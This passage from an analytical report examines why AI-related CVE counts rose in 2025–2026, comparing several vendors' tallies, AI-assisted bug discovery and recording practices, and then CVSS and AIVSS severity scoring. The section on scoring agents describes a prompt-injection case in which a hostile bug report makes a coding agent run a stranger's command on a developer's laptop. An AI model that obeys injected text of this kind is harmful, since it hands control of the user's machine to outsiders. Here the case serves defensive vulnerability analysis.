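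### How much of the rise is particular to AI software

We can adjust for the general rise in CVEs by dividing the growth factor for AI-related CVEs by the growth factor for all CVEs over the same period. A result of 1 means AI-related CVEs grew at the same rate as the total, and a result of 2 means their share of the total doubled.

GTIG's count includes at most 576 AI flaws in 2025, or 48 a month, and at least 1,500 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 188 a month, so the monthly rate rose at least 3.9-fold. The rate for all CVEs rose 1.9-fold, from about 4,000 a month in 2025 to 7,600 a month in January to August 2026, based on GTIG's implied total of 60,800 for those eight months. The growth factor for AI flaws was therefore at least about 2.1 times the factor for all CVEs.

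Eight months at the 2025 rate would have produced 384 AI flaws. If AI flaws had grown as fast as all CVEs, there would have been about 730. The actual number was over 1,500. The general rise in CVEs therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the increase, and about 70% is particular to AI software. There were also more AI products and more people examining them, so the AI-specific increase does not necessarily mean that the products became less secure.

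The same division for the other series gives quite different results.

| Whose count | What it covers | Periods compared | Growth of AI flaws | Growth of all flaws | AI growth divided by general growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Girnus and colleagues | All eight categories, including GPU drivers | 2024 to 2025 | 1.35-fold | 1.18-fold | 1.1 |
| Girnus and colleagues | LLM tools and applications | 2024 to 2025 | 1.80-fold | 1.18-fold | 1.5 |
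| Girnus and colleagues | Agentic AI | 2024 to 2025 | 3.55-fold | 1.18-fold | 3.0 |
| GTIG | AI-related software, without most GPU flaws | Monthly average, 2025 to January–August 2026 | At least 3.9-fold | 1.9-fold | At least 2.1 |
| Kaspersky | AI and LLM services, including GitHub and BDU entries | Last quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | About 10-fold | At most 2.7-fold | At least 3.7 |
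| Solar | AI services, within a selection of flaws | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold | 0.8 |

The general growth in Kaspersky's row is an upper limit because it assumes that every month of the second quarter matched GTIG's August peak of 10,740, compared with 4,000 a month in 2025. Kaspersky's AI figure also includes entries from outside the CVE list, so its result is less certain than the others.

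AI software gained CVEs faster than software in general. The pattern appears reversed only in Solar's small sample. The difference was modest for AI as a whole in 2025 and large for agents. Based on the GTIG figures, AI applications and agents together appear to have roughly doubled their share of all CVEs in 2026, from about 1.2% to a still small 2.5%.

### Small bases and large percentages

The largest reported increase comes from Wallarm, an API security company. It counted 439 AI-related CVEs for 2024, up 1,025% from the previous year, according to Security Magazine's *Report finds 1,025% rise in AI vulnerabilities, many tied to APIs* (2025). That is 11.25 times the 2023 count, which was therefore 39.

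TrendAI's count for the same two years rose by 129%, from 692 to 1,583. That is an increase of 891 flaws, more than twice Wallarm's increase of 400. If TrendAI's count had also risen by 400, the increase would have been only 58%. The percentage increase in Wallarm's count is so high mainly because it started from very few AI flaws in 2023.

Wallarm and TrendAI report similar numbers of AI vulnerabilities for 2025 but very different growth, almost entirely because their 2024 figures differ. Wallarm's *2026 API ThreatStats Report* (2026) gives 2,185, up 398% from 439 in 2024. TrendAI gives 2,130, up 34.6% from 1,583.

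Part of Wallarm's increase may also come from a change in what it counted. In 2024, it linked 99% of its AI flaws, or about 435, to APIs. For 2025, it reported that only 36%, or 786 of 2,185, overlapped with API flaws. Such a large drop in one year suggests that Wallarm widened its definition of an AI flaw or narrowed its definition of an API flaw. If only the definition of an AI flaw changed, it is fairer to compare the API-linked flaws, which rose 81%, from about 435 to 786. That is close to TrendAI's 80.4% increase for LLM tools.

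Similar totals can also describe different things. TrendAI's 2,130 and Wallarm's 2,185 cover 2025, while GTIG's 2,076 covers 20 months and a narrower set of products. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 flaws for January to October 2026, but these are flaws in any software, included because their records credit an AI system as the finder. The same count for all of 2025 was 268, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. A chart of these four totals would show a nearly flat line, even though all four counts were rising.

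### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the 2026 CVE total. The international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) raised its forecast to about 66,000 after counts in the first few months exceeded its original projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. By late September, CISA had counted more than 67,000. Greig reported that experts then expected 96,000 by the end of the year, but the total passed 100,000 in November.

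If November and December each match October, the year will end with about 124,000 CVEs, nearly twice FIRST's revised figure. This projection is also rough, because monthly counts depend on how many people are available to check and publish reports. FIRST's forecasters say that counts often dip only because staff are on holiday or ill.

TrendAI forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026, an increase of 31 to 69%. Girnus and colleagues also suggested that AI's share of CVEs could exceed 5% if the trend continued. Both forecasts can be right only if the year's total is no more than 72,000 CVEs, of which 3,600 is 5%. With 124,000 CVEs, a 5% share would require 6,200 AI flaws, and TrendAI's range would be only 2.3 to 2.9% of the total.

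If AI flaws continue at their average rate for January to August, GTIG's count will reach about 2,250 by the end of the year. If they keep their share of the growing total, it will reach about 3,050. TrendAI also counts GPU and hardware flaws, for which it forecast 1,000 to 1,300. Adding these gives a rough estimate of 3,250 to 4,350, which extends from the upper half of TrendAI's range to well above it.

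The AI total could be even higher, because the hardware forecast dates from January, before the surge. If hardware flaws grew as fast as all CVEs, there would be about 2,300 of them, and the AI total could reach 5,400. That would be 50% above the top of TrendAI's range, but about 4.4% of all CVEs, the same share as in 2025.

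## Why have the counts risen?

The number of AI-related CVE records in a year is the product of four numbers:

CVE records = AI products × flaws per product × share of those flaws that people find that year × share of found flaws that get a record

Suppose there are 100 products with 50 flaws each. If people find 10% of the 5,000 flaws in a year, and 40% of those 500 get a CVE record, the count is 200. Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the count to 400. Because the numbers multiply, raising all four by half would make the count about five times as high.

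A rise in each of the four numbers has different implications for safety. More flaws per product would mean a typical product has become less safe. More products means more flaws overall, though each product may be as safe as before. If people find a larger share of the flaws, the count rises while the software stays the same, and developers can fix more of them. If a larger share of the flaws found gets a record, the count rises only because record-keeping has changed.

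### More products

Nobody counts all AI products, so the evidence on their number is indirect. MCP servers are the clearest case. The 95 CVEs that Girnus and colleagues counted for them in 2025 could not have existed before Anthropic released the protocol in late 2024. OpenClaw is just as new, and within weeks of its launch it had more stars (bookmarks by users) than any other project on GitHub, according to *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026).

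New products may not fully explain the rise, because a few products account for most of the records. Of the roughly 1,250 AI CVEs that Expel tracks, 770 (62%) are in ten products. Four of these, n8n (161), Langflow (121), OpenClaw (102) and Flowise (96), have 38% of the total.

These tallies are approximate. Expel's article gives LangChain 82 CVEs in one place and 55 in another. Kaspersky counted over 200 OpenClaw CVEs in the second quarter of 2026 alone, enough to rank OpenClaw 12th among all software projects. The website Radical Notion lists 680, including some for companion products.

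A product can have a high count because it is popular and attracts more researchers, because it connects to hundreds of other services and so has more code in which to make mistakes, or because its developers were careless. So n8n's 161 records don't show that it is less safe than an obscure tool with none, which researchers may never have examined.

### More scrutiny

Google's TensorFlow framework shows how strongly a CVE count can depend on who is looking for flaws. It had 7 CVEs in 2019, 35 in 2020, 201 in 2021, 164 in 2022 and 22 in 2023, according to stack.watch. In 2024 and 2025 it had 3 in total. The search for flaws changed in 2021, since TensorFlow's code can't plausibly have become six times as faulty in one year and almost faultless three years later. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2021051335* (2021), a single bulletin from that May, lists 108 TensorFlow flaws, more than half of the year's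 total.

Girnus and colleagues attribute the 2021 spike, which they call "artificial", to Google's own audit. TensorFlow's advisory list for that year includes internal finds but also credits outside researchers at the Chinese companies Baidu and Qihoo 360. Bug bounties also contributed to the counts. In 2022, a report through the bounty platform Huntr prompted the project's team to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code and fix those too, according to that year's list. The 2023 list credits several flaws to Qihoo 360 and at least one to Google's bounty programme for open-source software.

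The audit also explains less of the 2021 spike than people tend to think. TrendAI's count of AI-related CVEs rose by 345 that year, from 194 to 539. The TensorFlow count rose by 166, about half as much. If TrendAI counted the same TensorFlow flaws as stack.watch, its count of all other AI-related CVEs still more than doubled, from 159 to 338.

The fall after 2022 is harder to interpret. The researchers may have found most of what their methods could detect, or moved on to newer targets. The project could also have become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

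Contests also steer researchers' attention towards AI products. Pwn2Own pays researchers who demonstrate working attacks on chosen products, and its 2025 Berlin event was the first to include a category for AI infrastructure. One target was Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which runs models for other programs. Girnus and colleagues expect more reports in 2026 because, they say, a surge has typically followed each new category, but they give no figures. The Zero Day Initiative, the TrendAI programme that runs the contest, has received only 35 AI-related submissions, 15 of them about Nvidia products. A contest therefore adds few records directly, and any large effect would have to come from the other researchers it attracts.

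Most people who report software flaws are researchers or the makers of the software, so the count of flaws in LLM applications mainly reflects where they have been looking. Girnus and colleagues interpret the growth in this count as a sign that attackers are following AI into everyday use, but the count can't show that.

### Discovery with AI

Searching for vulnerabilities can take much less work with AI tools, and FIRST considers these tools the main cause of the surge in all CVEs in 2026, according to Help Net Security. Mozilla engineers, for example, built a system around Anthropic's models that found 271 bugs, and they fixed them all for a single Firefox release. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners.

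The CVE records contain little direct evidence of AI's role. Lbath and colleagues counted a record as AI-found if its credits, or a list from an AI lab or vendor, named an LLM-based system or its operator. These records rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but they made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026. Their increase accounts for about 4% of the rise in all CVEs.

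This is a lower bound, because 57% of the 2026 records name no finder, and people who used a model to find a flaw may not mention it. But for AI to account for the entire rise, it would have to have found more than 20 flaws for every one credited to it. The AI share also stayed flat during 2026, even though the monthly total nearly quadrupled. Perhaps other discovery and recording grew just as fast, or AI became such an ordinary tool that fewer people thought to credit it.

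Other counts of AI-found flaws are lower, partly because they cover shorter periods and fewer sources. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) reached VulnCheck's total of 1,061 by combining his list of Anthropic's finds with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers are known to have used 14 of these flaws. Counts also depend heavily on how credits are worded. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited its researchers and only one explicitly named Project Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic and its partners search important software with Mythos Preview.

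The timing of the surge is stronger evidence for AI than the credits are. Epoch AI (2026) found that high and critical CVEs at 21 large organisations jumped within months of the announcement of Mythos Preview. By July the monthly total was about five times the previous record of about 490. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, but says the announcements may also have made more people interested in looking for bugs. The multiples also change when older data are revised. Epoch AI first reported June's total as more than 3.5 times the previous record, but revisions to the 2025 data raised that record from about 440 to 490, so June's total is now about 3.2 times the record.

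Lbath and colleagues also found that the records vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after never growing more than 1.3-fold in a year between 2019 and 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues suggest that AI has helped vendors the most, because vendors could always read their own code. That seems likely, but some vendors may also have started to assign CVE numbers to flaws they would once have fixed quietly.

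#### Are AI-found flaws different?

GTIG compared flaws that AI had probably found with other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Half of the AI-found flaws, compared with 26% of the others, allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on a machine over a network. GTIG rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group for the higher ratings.

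Google thinks much of the gap exists because people often point their AI agents at critical infrastructure. Lbath and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. They compared AI-credited records with other records from the same issuers and found that about the same share had high or critical CVSS scores. The two studies use different ratings, but together they suggest that the choice of target matters more than any special ability of AI to find dangerous flaws.

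#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme shows how few AI finds have reached the CVE list so far.

| Date of the check | Findings | Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | Fixed | CVE records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 23,019 | 1,611 | Not given | 126 |
| September 2026 | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 or 421 | 70 or 82 |
| 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 7,349 | 629 | 230 |

The July and September figures come from Garrity's checks, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026). The apparent dip in the CVE column comes from a difference in sources. Garrity collected the 126 published records himself, whereas the September figures are what two of Anthropic's own lists contained. The 230 also include CVE numbers that Anthropic can't list yet. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company waits until the disclosure period has ended and the issuer has published the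 record.

The 37,966 initial findings are only candidates. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, but it sent 3,225 of those without an outside review, and they may include false alarms. The 230 CVE records amount to 4.5% of the reported findings and 0.6% of all candidates.

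Anthropic says that human review is the slowest step. Maintainers also decide whether to publish an advisory, and some just ship the fix. Anthropic noted in May that disclosed flaws lag behind what models can find because of the customary wait before disclosure. If all the remaining reported findings got CVE numbers, they would add about 4,850 records, more than twice the 2,290 AI-credited records that Lbath and colleagues counted. The totals could therefore keep rising for months even if Anthropic stopped searching today.

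Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts the quality of the findings. In September the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202), while Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, about twice as many. Five reported findings in curl, a widely used download tool, yielded one confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic's confirmation rate also includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The programme's results aren't trivial, since maintainers had fixed 629 flaws by November, but its 37,966 candidates don't belong in the same chart as published CVEs.

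Glasswing's published records mostly concern ordinary software such as LibreOffice, Wireshark and wolfSSL, so they do little to explain why AI software gained CVEs faster than other software. An AI tool that searched all code equally well would raise the CVE totals for AI software and other software by the same proportion. The AI total could rise faster if people used the tool on AI products more often, or if it worked especially well on them because so many are open source. Nobody has published the share of flaws in AI software that AI tools found.

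### Recording practice

Six CVE issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft) account for two-thirds of the rise in all CVEs in 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. Unlike the other four, GitHub and VulnCheck issue many numbers for other people's software. Both have expanded their cataloguing and "backfilled" old records, according to Help Net Security's account of the FIRST forecast. A backfilled record describes a flaw found earlier, so it raises the count without any new discovery. Neither source gives a figure for how many of the 2026 records were backfilled.

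Someone could use GitHub's data for 2025 to report either a fall or a steep rise in vulnerabilities. GitHub's reviewed advisories fell to 4,101, the lowest number in four years, because curators added fewer old flaws, according to daily.dev's summary of the data. Newly reported flaws rose by 19% in the same year. The number of CVE records that GitHub issued rose by 35%, compared with 21% for the CVE Program as a whole, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*.

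Reporting has also become easier. More than 1.7 million repositories now accept private vulnerability reports through GitHub, and projects went from publishing about 650 advisories a week there to more than 5,000 in the first months of 2026. An advisory doesn't need a CVE number, though, so it adds to the CVE count only if somebody asks for one.

Gooding reports that OpenClaw published over 200 GitHub advisories within three weeks of going viral, and that 170 of them had no CVE number. VulnCheck, whose customers wanted CVE numbers for them, contacted two of the maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied that GitHub advisories were fine for now. VulnCheck then called "dibs" on all 170, which is an informal way for a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to tell other CNAs that it plans to evaluate a flaw. MITRE objected that dibs apply to a particular vulnerability, not to everything from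 one supplier, and VulnCheck conceded that a bulk request was probably the wrong format.

Some people in the field thought MITRE was being pedantic, while others asked why a flaw with a public GitHub advisory needs a CVE number. One practical reason is that many companies' scanning tools look only for CVE numbers. VulnCheck has since issued records for individual OpenClaw flaws, such as CVE-2026-53833, whose entry at GCVE links to the original GitHub advisory. If all 170 advisories had received numbers in the same month, OpenClaw's count would have risen by 170 without anyone finding a new flaw. Some of the 200 or more CVEs that Kaspersky counted in the second quarter may have come from numbering flaws that were already public.

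The people credited with finding vulnerabilities have changed too. Lbath and colleagues found 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Before that, their share had fallen every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that AI models have made it easier for people without a track record to find vulnerabilities. Easier reporting and more publicity could also have drawn newcomers in. A "first-time finder" is a name that hasn't appeared in a CVE record since 2018, so an experienced researcher who starts a company under a new name can count as a newcomer.

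### A sceptical analysis

Empirical Security looked for an AI-driven surge in the CVE data and mostly didn't find one. Its analyst fitted a statistical model to the monthly totals since 2017 and found that the growth rate increased in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He then examined the 100 most prolific CNAs individually. Only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months, while the rest had held steady or declined. VulnCheck and VulnDB had been accelerating since they started publishing, which he attributes to their growing capacity.

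He also criticises analysts who choose a set of CNAs, add up their records and announce an AI spike. Epoch AI's total for 21 organisations is open to this objection, although Epoch AI chose those organisations to exclude less reliable sources.

The analysis has weaknesses, some of which its author acknowledges. The model assumes exponential growth, which can't last, and fits issuers like Oracle poorly because they don't publish monthly. A bigger problem is that the analysis seems to date from around June 2026, before the highest monthly totals. Lbath and colleagues had data to the end of October and found increases at about two-thirds of the largest issuers. The two analyses also measure different things, because a CNA can publish more records each year while its growth rate stays the same.

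The older trend can't explain the 2026 count either. The fastest growth in all CVEs in TrendAI's series was 39%, in 2024. The same growth in 2026 would have produced about 55,000 records between January and October, but there were almost 90,000. Empirical Security is right that CVE counts were accelerating before AI tools could find many flaws, and that issuers differ enormously, but about 35,000 records remain unexplained.

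### Telling the causes apart

Changes in how flaws are recorded are the easiest cause of the rise to isolate. If a GitHub advisory appears months before the CVE record for the same flaw, the later record doesn't reflect a new discovery. The security engineer Jerry Gamblin runs a tracker that compares the two every hour for OpenClaw, according to Gooding. None of the published totals for AI software appears to be adjusted for such delays.

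In old software, the age of the faulty code helps show whether counts rose because of better searching or worse programming. Lbath and colleagues found that, in code they could date, monthly reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Recent carelessness can't explain that increase because the bugs are too old. The dates are available for most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3% of other records.

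This method doesn't work for agent platforms, which are too new to have old bugs. A flaw found in OpenClaw in March 2026 may reflect hasty programming, an intense search or both. Kaspersky blames the developers of AI tools, who it says care more about new functions than about security. That may well be true of them, but careful developers could also have accumulated a long list of CVEs if people had searched their products as intensely.

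APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), another account of the FIRST forecast, reports that software makers are releasing updates no more often than before, but that people are identifying more flaws per release. More frequent releases therefore don't explain the rise. The number of flaws identified per release depends on both how many exist and how hard people look, so this finding doesn't settle why the counts have risen.

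Researchers could estimate how many flaws a product has from the overlap between different teams' discoveries. Suppose two teams search the same product independently and each finds 40 flaws, 10 of which are the same. Each team has found a quarter of the flaws the other found, which suggests that the product has about 160 flaws that such teams could find. Repeating the searches a year later would show whether the number had grown. However, teams that use the same AI model are likely to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

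CVE records can't be used for this estimate because each flaw gets one number, no matter how many people find it. Bug bounty platforms receive the duplicate reports, so they could make the estimate for the AI products they cover.

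## What do severity scores say about AI vulnerabilities?

A count of CVE records doesn't show how severe the flaws are, so people who quote the totals often add how many have a high or critical CVSS score. To produce a score, someone makes eight judgements about a flaw and enters them into a formula. Several of those judgements are unusually hard to make when the flaw involves an AI agent, and nearly half the records in the largest collection of AI flaws have no score.

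### How a base score is calculated

Most published scores are base scores, which describe the flaw itself and leave out any particular user's circumstances. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines the metrics and the numerical value of each choice.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV) | From where the attacker can strike | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
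| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | How badly the attack damages each of them | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

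The eighth metric, scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary, for instance from a program in a sandbox to the computer around it. If it doesn't, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the damage crosses a boundary, FIRST multiplies the sum by 1.08 and raises the values for the low and high privilege levels to 0.68 and 0.5. In that case, it calculates Impact as 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵, where B is the expression in square brackets above.

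Suppose a flaw gives an attacker complete control of a program, so that C, I and A are all high. The expression in brackets is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, and Impact is 5.87. If the attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without an account, special conditions or any action by a user, Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a critical score.

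If the scorer instead treats the attack as local and thinks a user has to open something, Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 1.83. The sum is now 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8. The flaw is no longer critical, although the attacker ends up with exactly the same control. The formula gives these scores for the other combinations:

| Attack vector | User interaction | Score if no boundary is crossed | Score if a boundary is crossed |
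| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | None | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Network | Required | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Local | None | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Local | Required | 7.8 | 8.6 |

FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the CVSS formula until its scores roughly matched those categories. The weights in the formula therefore don't measure anything directly. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw it considered high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical, so a count of critical flaws can include some that the group considered high.

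### Why agents are hard to score

Suppose a stranger posts a bug report online that contains a prompt injection. A coding agent on a developer's laptop reads the report, and the stranger's command runs on the laptop.

When an agent reads a hostile bug report, the attack resembles both a network attack and a local one. The text came over the internet, but FIRST reserves the network value for a component "bound to the network stack", and its definition of a local attack includes tricking someone into opening a malicious document.

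User interaction is just as unclear. FIRST tells scorers to consider whether a separate user, or a process that the user started, has to take part. A developer who told the agent in the morning to work through all open bug reports started the process but never opened this report. If the agent checks for new reports every hour by itself, no user has to take part. One scorer could reasonably arrive at 9.8 and another at 7.8.

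Attack complexity is rated low if the attacker can expect repeatable success. A language model may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, which is an argument for rating it high. That rating would lower the score from 9.8 to 8.1, even though the attacker could retry by posting ten more bug reports.

The damage also depends on what the user has connected to the agent. FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case. If an attack needs a particular configuration, they should score the product as if it had that configuration. A flaw that works only when the user has turned off confirmation prompts therefore gets the same score as one that works for everybody.

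A company can correct for this with "environmental" metrics. If it runs the agent in a container with access to very little, it can lower the ratings for all three kinds of damage from high to low, which reduces the score from 9.8 to 7.3. But issuers normally publish only the base score, since they don't know how each customer has set up the product.

Scorers disagree about ordinary software too, though agents give them more to disagree about. According to NIST, the issuer of CVE-2021-47732 decided that the attack needed no user interaction, but an NVD analyst thought that someone had to click a link or open a file. Under the scoring formula, this change lowers the score from 7.2 to 6.1, or from high to medium. For CVE-2020-36891, another NIST comparison shows a disagreement about whether the damage crosses a security boundary, which changes the score by 0.8 points.

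The newer CVSS version 4.0 deals with part of the problem. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that this version divides required user interaction into passive and active, and rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. A scorer could use the separate damage ratings to record that a hijacked agent can also reach the user's email. The score still doesn't reflect how much freedom a particular user has given the agent.

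### A scale for agents

OWASP, the non-profit that publishes the list of ten LLM risks, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Huang (2026) announced the current draft in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS is based on the premise that an ordinary flaw does more harm in a program that can act by itself.

According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with an Agentic AI Risk Score, a threat multiplier, and a factor for existing protections. The agentic score comes from ten "amplification factors". Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* lists autonomy and memory among the things it measures.

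An earlier draft averaged the CVSS score and the agentic score before adjusting for threat, so a flaw could score lower in an agent than in a program with no agent. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in an agent with an agentic score of 6 came out at 7.9 before the adjustment. OWASP now describes the agentic part as an amplification of the CVSS score. It also warns against treating ordinal ratings as points on an even scale, because a rating of 8 is worse than a rating of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

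The factors in AIVSS suit agents better than those in CVSS, but AIVSS seems unlikely to improve the public counts. An AIVSS score depends on what an agent can do and reach in a specific installation, so the issuer of a CVE record can't assign one score that applies to every installation. A company could use AIVSS to rank flaws in its own agents if its staff apply the factors consistently.

### Missing scores

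TrendAI's severity figures are the most detailed for AI software as a whole and use CVSS version 3. Of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, Girnus and colleagues found 360 critical, 1,233 high, 1,397 medium and 267 low. The other 2,829 had no score.

Of the 3,257 records with a severity score, 1,593 (48.9%) are rated critical or high. Those 1,593 flaws make up 26.2% of all records, scored and unscored. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and TrendAI's report once mistakenly gives 26.2% as the share of "scored" flaws.

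The true share of severe flaws could be anywhere from 26%, if every unscored flaw were medium or low, to 73%, if every one were high or critical. The 48.9% figure is a good estimate only if the unscored flaws resemble the scored ones, which nobody has checked. A record that has only a version 4.0 score would also count as unscored here, however severe the flaw.

The gaps matter even more when Girnus and colleagues compare kinds of AI software:

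| Category | CVEs, 2018–2025 | High or critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 46.5% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 45.1% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 40.5% |
| AI model security | 876 | 40.3% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 38.2% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 32.9% |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | 27% |
| GPU and AI hardware | 3,127 | 18% |

TrendAI concludes that newer kinds of AI software carry disproportionately high risk because of rapid adoption, complex integrations and inconsistent security. But its percentages for the eight categories seem to be shares of all records, including those without a score. All eight are below 48.9%, the share for scored records overall. If they were also shares of scored records, at least one would normally be 48.9% or higher, though an unusual pattern of overlap between categories could produce an exception. Weighted by category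 size, the eight average about 30%, much closer to the 26.2% for all records.

If so, a category can look safe merely because many of its records have no score. GPU and hardware flaws would include about 563 severe ones, leaving about 1,030 among the 2,959 records outside that category. If 37% of the GPU and hardware records and 71% of the others had scores, the severe share of scored records would be 48.9% in both groups, and GPU and hardware flaws would no longer look less severe. TrendAI doesn't publish the number of scored records in each category, so it isn't possible to tell how much the ranking would change if it counted only those records.

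The early years suggest that the gap is large for hardware. GPU flaws dominated the collection from 2018 to 2020, yet only one of the 178 AI-related CVEs from 2018 was rated high or critical, and only three of the 201 from 2019. Girnus and colleagues describe GPU flaws as mostly memory errors that let an attacker gain privileges. A flaw of that kind that gives a local user with a basic account full control scores 7.8, above the 7.0 threshold for high severity. Missing scores are therefore a more likely explanation for the low counts than a lack of severe flaws. They would also exaggerate the rise in severe AI flaws, which TrendAI puts at 20 in 2020 and 641 in 2025.

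Girnus and colleagues also point to the Zero Day Initiative, where 8 of 35 AI-related submissions (23%) were critical, compared with 11.1% of the scored records in their main collection. They take this as a sign that offensive research finds more dangerous bugs. However, the programme pays for flaws, so researchers have a reason to submit their most serious ones. With only 35 submissions, rating two or three differently would also noticeably change the percentage.

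### Are AI flaws becoming more severe?

The number of severe AI flaws is rising, but their share may not be. In TrendAI's data, high and critical flaws rose 32%, from 484 in 2024 to 641 in 2025, while all AI-related CVEs rose 34.6%. Girnus and colleagues attribute the long-term rise partly to "genuinely more dangerous vulnerabilities", but severe flaws made up nearly the same share of AI-related CVEs in both years, 30.6% in 2024 and 30.1% in 2025.

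The number of critical flaws fell from 141 in 2024 to 124 in 2025, or from 8.9% of the year's AI records to 5.8%. This could be another effect of missing scores. The 2025 share would equal the 2024 share if about 66 of the unscored flaws from 2025 were critical, which is possible in a collection with 2,829 unscored records.

The critical share also fell in a separate count from Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026). Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the total rose about tenfold to 935, while critical flaws rose almost fivefold to 119. The critical share therefore fell from about a quarter to 12.7%.

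The share of flaws rated critical fell, but there were still about 95 more critical flaws to patch than in the earlier quarter. The figures don't support the idea that the typical AI flaw is becoming more dangerous. Researchers who search a new product thoroughly tend to report its minor flaws along with the serious ones, which could lower the critical share. A growing number of entries without a score could also lower it, if Kaspersky includes them in the total.

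As a baseline, Lbath and colleagues found that 46% of scored CVEs across all software were high or critical in 2025, and 56% from July to October 2026. They used the issuer's score where there was one, then CISA's, then the NVD's. The share also rose among a fixed set of issuers, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the later months of 2026, so new organisations issuing records don't fully explain the increase.

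TrendAI's 48.9% is the right figure to compare with this baseline because both are shares of scored records. Using the 26.2% instead would wrongly suggest that AI software has far milder flaws than other software. The 48.9% covers eight years, but 61% of the AI records date from 2024 and 2025, when the baseline was between 42 and 46%. AI flaws may therefore be slightly more severe than average, although a gap of a few points could easily disappear if the missing scores were added.

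The rising baseline also affects how to interpret any count for 2026. If severe flaws in AI software follow the general pattern, their number will grow faster than the total number of AI-related CVEs, even if nothing specific to AI changes.

GTIG's figure of roughly 3% of flaws rated above medium doesn't belong in this comparison because, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, GTIG uses its own risk ratings instead of CVSS.

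### Fewer scores from the NVD

In April 2026, the NVD narrowed its priorities to three groups of CVEs. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists them as flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined in a 2021 presidential order. Critical software includes software that runs with elevated privileges, has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, or controls access to data.

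NIST made the change because it could not keep up with submissions. According to NIST, its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

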